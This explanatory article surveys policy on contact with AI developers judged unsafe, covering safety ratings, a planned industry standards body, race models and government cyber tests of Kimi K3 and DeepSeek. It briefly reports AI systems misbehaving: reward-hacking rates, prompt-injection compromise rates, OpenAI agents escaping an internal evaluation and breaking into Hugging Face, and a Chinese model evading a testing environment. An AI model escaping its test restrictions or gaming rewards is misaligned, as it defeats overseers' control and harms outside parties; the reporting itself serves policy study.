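# Keeping contact with AI developers judged unsafe

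## Who judges a developer unsafe, and what contact can mean

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and supply them to the public, businesses and governments. Some governments, testing organisations and rival companies consider particular developers dangerous because of how the developers or their models behave. That judgment seldom stops a developer from building models, so those who made it must decide whether to keep meeting the company, testing its models and warning it of problems, or to end contact.

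A developer judged unsafe is a company that others consider unsafe, whether or not they are right. A coalition is the group of parties that share this judgement and could act on it together, which can be a formal alliance or just a few officials and executives who agree. Isolation means cutting or minimising contact, often alongside bans, sanctions or exclusion from shared bodies. Conditional engagement is contact that continues or deepens only while the developer meets stated conditions.

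Regulatory coalitions and AI developers often meet directly. The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to assemble a "regulatory coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other companies attended the launch of a set of industry-backed principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026.

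### Who judges, and on what grounds

Governments tend to act on incidents and on national security. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced that it would legislate safety duties for developers of the most capable models (Piper Alderman, a law firm, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). The same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website. In the United States, the worry was misuse. The government had Anthropic restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #77*.

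Evaluators, the organisations that test models, look at safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing or assisting harm) and at how models behave when left to work alone. Their verdicts depend heavily on what they measure, so the same developer can look careful on one test and careless on another. The testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its figures. On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best: attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. On reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

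Rival companies know the technology well and have the most to gain from a harsh verdict. Max von Thun, a director at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many in the industry hold their safety views sincerely. He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend huge sums while cheaper competitors catch up. Many of those competitors are Chinese and publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall. Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months in September 2026. An open-weight release therefore both removes a safety control and undercuts rivals' prices, and a rival's complaint about it may rest on either. Complaints about distillation, the training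 of one model on another's outputs without its developer's permission, may also rest on safety or commercial interest.

Employees see more than any of these groups but are often the least free to speak. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticized the company for undermining it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

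A developer can also be judged unsafe for refusing to make commitments, though this ground is awkward for the companies most likely to invoke it. The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

### What safety ratings measure

Published ratings are the closest thing to a common basis for these judgements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' policies for handling catastrophic risk. The researchers, all from the risk-management group SaferAI, drew their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a company should state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. For each warning sign, such as a model reaching a given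 capability, it should specify how strong its safeguards must be and commit to pausing if they cannot reach that strength.

Stelling and colleagues broke this ideal into 65 weighted criteria under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They gave a score, a supporting quotation and a reason for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Since companies could score much higher by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry, the low scores are hard to explain merely by the industry's youth.

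The study has limits that matter to anyone deciding which developers to shun. It scores commitments on paper, which may not match practice, and it pays less attention to how good a commitment is than to whether it is present. The scoring also involves subjective judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company that has published no framework gets no score, and three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, still had not published one by mid-2026. Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors are doing, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards collectively. This matters for isolation because a reckless developer outside a coalition can loosen the rules inside it.

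The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is broader. It covers nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, governance and what it calls existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's. Seven outside experts graded evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows their overall grades beside those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

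| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not rated | F (0.33) |

The scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI lost part of a grade on a change of 0.03 points, because C+ starts at 2.3. xAI and DeepSeek fell much further, and both dropped from D to F on governance and accountability, although two extra indicators in the newer edition make the comparison a little rough. The three failing companies come from three continents, so the index doesn't support the idea that unsafe development is specific to China. Missing documentation also counts heavily against a company.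 The reviewers told DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full framework, but a company can be more careful than its documents show.

A developer can also be less careful than its rating suggests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence up to early June. In July, OpenAI's own agents escaped the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The institute also found that reassuring public statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what the companies did, which is a reason for caution about any rating that relies on stated commitments.

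Both assessments ranked Anthropic first, but neither sets a score below which a company is too dangerous to deal with, so a coalition has to choose its own threshold. All twelve companies would fall below a threshold of 50% on the SaferAI scale. The best mark for existential safety on the Institute's scale was D+.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Ratings can do no more than embarrass a developer. A standards body might have more force, and the three companies at the top of the Institute's table are trying to set one up. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be based on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic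 AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, "frontier" being the industry's word for the most capable models.

The companies had wanted a body under federal supervision, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of their competitor Meta, had also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

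*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the plan, summarising The Information's reporting. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Candidates discussed for the leadership included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list.

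Meta and many open-source developers were expected to fall outside the first round of assessments. The reported reason is that "frontier model" has no settled definition and the Authority would write its own; developers whose models later crossed the threshold could come under its standards. Some in the industry fear a barrier to entry that shuts out open-source developers while their larger competitors write the rules. It seems at least as serious a worry that developers outside the first round would escape its scrutiny. The Authority would then have the least contact with developers of open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released and which Gray Swan's tracker found generally easier to manipulate than closed ones.

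As of 4 December 2026, the Authority was still a plan. No credible report of its launch had appeared, its membership rules and enforcement powers were unsettled, and the companies' target dates had not passed.

### Contact as a ladder

"Contact" ranges from running a downloaded model on one's own computer to working in the company's offices. Roughly speaking, closer forms of contact need more consent from the developer and usually give it more in return. A coalition can have several forms of contact at once.

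Arm's-length testing is the lowest level of contact. The tester evaluates a model through public access or released weights, and the developer provides nothing beyond what it offers any customer. The developer sees the results only if the tester publishes them. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that publication will start a "race to the top". Testers cannot evaluate unreleased models this way.

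The next form of contact is written questions. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies on matters that public documents leave unclear, such as whistleblower protections and the use of outside testers. The company chooses what to write in reply, and the questions show it what its critics care about. It can use its answers to correct public misunderstandings or just to improve its image.

Private talks allow follow-up questions and bargaining. On 3 December 2026, US officials met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, including Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the officials secured deadlines of 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies kept a voluntary arrangement and access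 to officials in Washington. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as leaving the United States with a self-regulatory framework. A missed deadline would therefore mainly damage a signatory's reputation. Where two sides will not meet, a broker, a third party that both can tolerate, may carry information or proposals between them.

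Information exchange is a standing, two-way flow of technical facts. Its narrowest form is an incident channel, an agreed line for warning another party quickly about a serious AI incident. Ayush recounts in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks, says IndiaAI* that the United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026. A wider exchange might cover attacks that defeat safeguards, or methods for testing them. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so the coalition has to be careful about what it shares. The usual answer is selective information sharing, which means giving safety knowledge widely while withholding from incautious actors whatever would speed up their development. Developers, in turn, will disclose less if they expect their reports to lead to prosecution. Australia's plan would oblige them to report incidents rapidly, but Piper Alderman points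 out that the announcement did not say whether the government could use those reports against the companies that file them.

With pre-release access, the developer gives an evaluator a model before the public has it. The evaluator can find a danger while there is still time to act on it, and the developer gets the findings early. When the evaluator is a government, the developer may also get something close to permission to release the model. OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would in effect turn this practice into a formal licence.

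Embedded evaluators are at the top. They are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. They can see things that never reach a test report, such as which warnings managers overruled, how a half-trained model behaves, and what the company runs internally before release. The company gets early criticism and a claim to credibility that its own word could not earn, but it gives up a good deal of secrecy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November 2026 that federal law require such assessors and give them the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of them.

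### Sanctions alongside contact

A government can tighten sanctions on a developer without reducing contact with it, because sanctions limit what the developer can buy, sell or release, while contact determines what each side knows about the other. The US government had Anthropic restrict two models on national security grounds and within months was meeting the company to agree on dates for audits. It also agreed with China on an incident channel and another round of talks. Meanwhile, members of Congress were pressing for tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and US officials were alleging that leading Chinese developers had military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

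One bill before Congress would combine contact with AI developers and judgment of their safety. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of three current proposals, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could then block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the bill's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

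## The arguments for contact and for isolation

Supporters of contact with a developer judged unsafe and supporters of isolation mostly agree that the developer is dangerous, but they disagree about what talking to it would change. They also tend to picture different conversations. Supporters of contact usually have in mind officials and technical experts exchanging information with their counterparts in a rival country, while opponents often worry about negotiations in which the head of an AI company can say no.

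### The case for contact

A government that stops talking to a developer loses one way of finding out what the developer is doing. Jeannette Chu, senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this argument about China in July 2026, two months after the United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes her as saying that talks provide "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Without talks, she said, the United States would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

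This argument works even if the talks never produce an agreement. But Chinese officials can infer that their counterparts are looking for weaknesses, and they will presumably try to hide the failures most useful as an early warning.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the research institute RAND, argues for getting to know Chinese experts early, because governments may need to cooperate quickly after a failure of autonomous weapons or a large accident. Even meetings that only restate what both sides already agree on would build relationships and some trust. The paper's evidence is a Cold War case in which earlier contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

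Contact may also improve the developer's safety practices. An accident at a careless developer can harm people far beyond its own country, so its rivals have a selfish reason to help it become more careful. The developers with the weakest safeguards have the most to learn, and isolation would cut them off from the people best able to teach them. Those people could also learn from the developers they help. RAND points out that all three of China's AI regulations in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing.

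Finally, talks may stop each side from misreading the other's intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the belief that a country must be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The paper presents the reasoning behind this belief as a game between two countries. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing therefore gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

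Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs understate the dangers of racing. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that no such certainty exists and that a country can influence what its opponent does. Misjudging an opponent can have serious consequences. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to take atomic weapons seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

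### The case for isolation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, are much less hopeful about talking to the companies. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they tell policymakers that a plan that needs the consent of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is probably the wrong plan. They also argue that Altman could not bring about a halt himself. If he tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and if he succeeded, other developers would carry on.

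They also don't trust the executives. At least one of them had dealt with every leading lab head by 2025, and they name only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as having consistently kept his word, a judgement they hold with low confidence. They want policymakers to consult people who know how to make AI chips, build data centres and monitor whether foreign countries are complying.

Their point about Altman's limited power is the harder one to answer, because it applies even to an honest executive. But it is an argument against giving companies a veto, and much contact doesn't give them one. For example, an evaluator can test a company's unreleased model without asking the company whether the law should allow the model.

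One objection to friendlier forms of contact is that they make a developer look respectable. Connor Leahy and Gabe, who also want AI companies to stop, criticize safety advocates for supporting responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to match its safety measures to the capabilities of its models. They say companies use these policies to "safety-wash" continued development. They add that Dario Amodei used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

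Talks may also give the developer more time. A company that keeps training models during a negotiation loses little if the talks drag on, and a coalition may delay sanctions for fear of ending them. The coalition could set a deadline or make a pause in training a condition of talking, but it would need enough leverage to make the company accept.

Leahy and Gabe mainly accuse safety advocates of lying to keep their ties with AI companies. They use "lying" to mean hiding beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people, even without stating anything false. An advocate who privately wants a halt might publicly endorse something milder, hoping to keep influence over the companies and seem reasonable to politicians. Politicians then conclude that few experts want a halt, which makes a halt harder to achieve and gives the next advocate more reason to keep quiet.

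Leahy and Gabe's evidence is a large number of private conversations, which outsiders can't check. Several readers of the essay objected to the word "lying". One gave the example of a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 but argues for $15 because it might pass. This is dishonest only if the campaigner conceals the preference for $20. Another reader asked whether most people at funders and AI companies hold the belief Leahy and Gabe accuse them of hiding. Some of those who stay silent may simply disagree. Still, a developer can withdraw access from a critic, so critics with access have a reason to soften what they say. A coalition would be prudent not to rely entirely on these critics' judgement.

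The case for isolating Chinese developers is about competition as well as safety. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responds to the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It recommends gathering better evidence about Chinese models while the United States takes steps to "go on offense" against their developers and degrade them. It rejects both banning the models and doing nothing. CNAS alleges that these developers smuggle American-designed chips, use foreign data centres to get around export controls and distil American models. If so, they would probably exploit anything useful they learned in a meeting about safety just as readily.

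### Karnofsky's intermediate position

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out a position between the two. He imagined an AI company, Magma, that expects to be able to build world-transforming AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. It may lose control of its own system if it goes ahead, but a less careful developer may build one instead if it holds back. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers.

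In his scheme, Magma and other cautious developers work with a monitoring body called IAIA, a name inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed agency. It would track every major AI project and judge whether its precautions were good enough. At first it would use discussion and public criticism. It could also endorse careful companies, which would help them recruit staff and perhaps obtain computing power. If persuasion failed, it could recommend penalties or a shutdown, or order them if it had the legal authority. As a last resort, it might urge governments to suppress a dangerous project, even by threatening military action.

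IAIA would therefore keep talking to incautious developers while holding the power to punish them in reserve. The possibility of punishment gives developers a reason to listen, but it also gives those with something to hide a reason to keep IAIA out.

Karnofsky proposes sharing information selectively. Cautious developers and IAIA would spread evidence about how dangerous AI is, methods for controlling it and warnings about security holes, since even a reckless developer might act on them. They would keep model weights and anything else likely to speed up development from incautious actors. If information would both improve safety and speed up development, they might share it privately with developers they considered cautious, deciding case by case.

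Much safety knowledge can also be misused. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A developer can use the technique to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to follow the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Similarly, a set of tasks for measuring whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out better.

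Sharing safety research can help the recipient in ways that are hard to predict at the time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how AI models work internally, largely to find out whether they are safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of advanced chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities can involve secrets about the weapons themselves, which a partner might learn through the collaboration.

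Sharing knowledge can be risky even when it only makes AI safer. RAND worries that more reliable AI would encourage China to use it in military systems where it was still not reliable enough. It considers it safer to discuss topics like risk-management procedures, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning the capabilities or behaviour that should cause alarm. That seems sensible for a first meeting, but a developer whose model helps anyone write malware also needs technical help. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, though it thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

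Karnofsky also left open how to decide who is cautious. Safety ratings wouldn't resolve this, since the raters set no threshold. He assumed for simplicity that Magma and IAIA had good intentions and trusted each other.

By July 2025 Karnofsky had joined Anthropic. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common view that AI companies all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. He is not a neutral observer, since Anthropic is in the race itself. But if he is right, talks that reassure developers racing out of fear won't do much to slow those that simply want to go fast.

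### A model of racing developers

A small mathematical model helps to show when contact would make a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

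A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by reducing its safety to just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. The payoffs are equal when s = D/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

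With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to reduce its safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Staying behind gives it the same payoff, which is half of 0.4. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.3. That is more than the 0.25 it could expect from staying behind, so it would overtake the leader.

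| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

In the model, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, which is a strong argument for any talks that can achieve it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. But there is also some support for isolation. Export controls that doubled the lead would improve safety just as much if they didn't make the rivals more hostile. If they doubled enmity too, the benefit would disappear.

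The last row shows the danger of near parity. A leader that is barely ahead takes very few precautions, so talks could do harm by revealing to both sides how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

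The situation here is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they then have little reason to cut corners on safety. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a strong leader will cut corners if a rival is close behind.

For less hostile teams, openness can be safer than secrecy. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the chance of disaster is 30% if capabilities are public and 33% if they are private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder building trust. A coalition that hides its progress to avoid a close race may therefore make it harder to reduce enmity.

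### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves more luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues account for with a quantity called decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, each side has an even chance whatever it does. When it is 1, a score lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning, and at 10, the same lead gives an 88% chance. Armstrong and colleagues' result is the case in which decisiveness is infinite.

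Luck makes cutting corners less attractive, because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. Two rivals who discover that they are close may then decide the extra risk isn't worth taking. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, private information was more dangerous than public information when decisiveness was below about 6, and public information was more dangerous above that level. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and early research, and high near the end of a race.

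Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his country's missile production without backing up his claims. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Disclosure can also speed up a race, as it did in 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the Americans that they were behind in a close race. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

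Nobody has measured how decisive winning the race to build advanced AI would be. More is known about how close the race is, because public benchmarks let developers compare their released models. Talks about those models would therefore reveal little that could set off a closer race, though talks about unreleased models might reveal more.

Who should receive help also depends on whether a losing developer can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can, but a developer in second place can also run a dangerous test or release a dangerous model. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's precautions also counted, the race became more dangerous overall. Less capable developers had a reason to be more careful, because their choices now mattered even if they lost. But each side received only part of the benefit of its own caution, and the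 resulting neglect of safety outweighed the weaker side's extra care. *Information in risky technology races*, a shorter account of the work, concludes that policymakers should in this case pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. This fits poorly with the idea that safety knowledge should go first to the developers with the weakest safeguards.

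### What the models leave out

Both models treat enmity as fixed, so they can show that a less hostile race would be safer, but not whether a meeting would reduce the hostility. Nobody in either model can voluntarily disclose information, spy on a rival or bluff, although Emery-Xu and colleagues list disclosure, spying and binding agreements among the subjects for later work.

A more serious omission for the question of contact is that neither model lets the slowdown from precautions vary. Much of the case for sharing safety knowledge is that it reduces this slowdown. Both models also assume that teams know how dangerous their own choices are. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would behave differently, and talks might do the most good by changing its mind. Neither model includes governments or evaluators outside the race, so nobody can impose sanctions or make contact conditional.

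Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a possible deal in which the side that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides have an interest in keeping the deal even if no one enforces it. Such a deal demands more than exchanging safety advice, because the leader has to offer something valuable enough to make restraint worthwhile. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

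People may not behave as these models predict. In an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they fell behind, and less likely when they were ahead.

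These patterns come from exploratory analysis of a simplified game, and the participants were not running AI companies. But they are a reason for caution about plans to weaken a developer while it can still build dangerous models, because such plans would put the developer in the position in which participants took more risks.

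## Testing Chinese models without their developers' help

Governments can test a published AI model whether or not its developer will talk to them, and many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. In July 2026 the British and American governments jointly tested one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, within a week of its release. The results were detailed but came from only two tests.

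### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in the meantime. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. Moonshot then released the weights as promised, though under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

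The first test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each of its 41 tasks uses a real flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks, scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

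The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven.

That single success matters more than the average, because an attacker can keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, at least one of ten new attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. Real attackers would have a harder time, because the simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains a deliberate route in. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial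 access. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Irregular, a private testing company, reached broadly similar conclusions. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but produced no verified solution on the hardest set of tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't explain further, but the weights were not yet public, so the institutes presumably had to use a copy of the model running on someone else's computers. A tester in that position can't inspect or remove the operator's filters, may run into limits on use, and reveals its questions to the operator, which is especially awkward for a government with secret tests.

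In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, with a filter active and the model reasoning before it answered, and then through another host, with neither. Because the filter and the reasoning changed together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filter, but it does show that "Kimi K3" can refer to rather different products.

The limited selection of tests made the overall result less certain. The institutes estimated Kimi K3's general cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tests for other models. They updated the assessment on 12 August, after the weights came out, but the estimate still relies on ExploitBench.

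There appears to be no public record that either institute consulted Moonshot, or that Moonshot replied to the findings. The company also did not immediately comment when an American firm criticised Kimi K3's cyber controls in August, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The institutes and Moonshot may have been in contact privately. If they weren't, the institutes lost a chance to ask for the weights a few days early, run their full set of tests and explain the results to Moonshot before the release became irreversible.

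### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI had more control when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran the published weights on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results.

DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. The table gives some of CAISI's scores.

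| Benchmark | Skill tested | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

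DeepSeek had not reported results for the last three benchmarks, where it did much worse. Developers can choose which results to publish, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some of the questions private, so its estimate is probably better.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI converted the abilities into a points scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by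 about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve roughly 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

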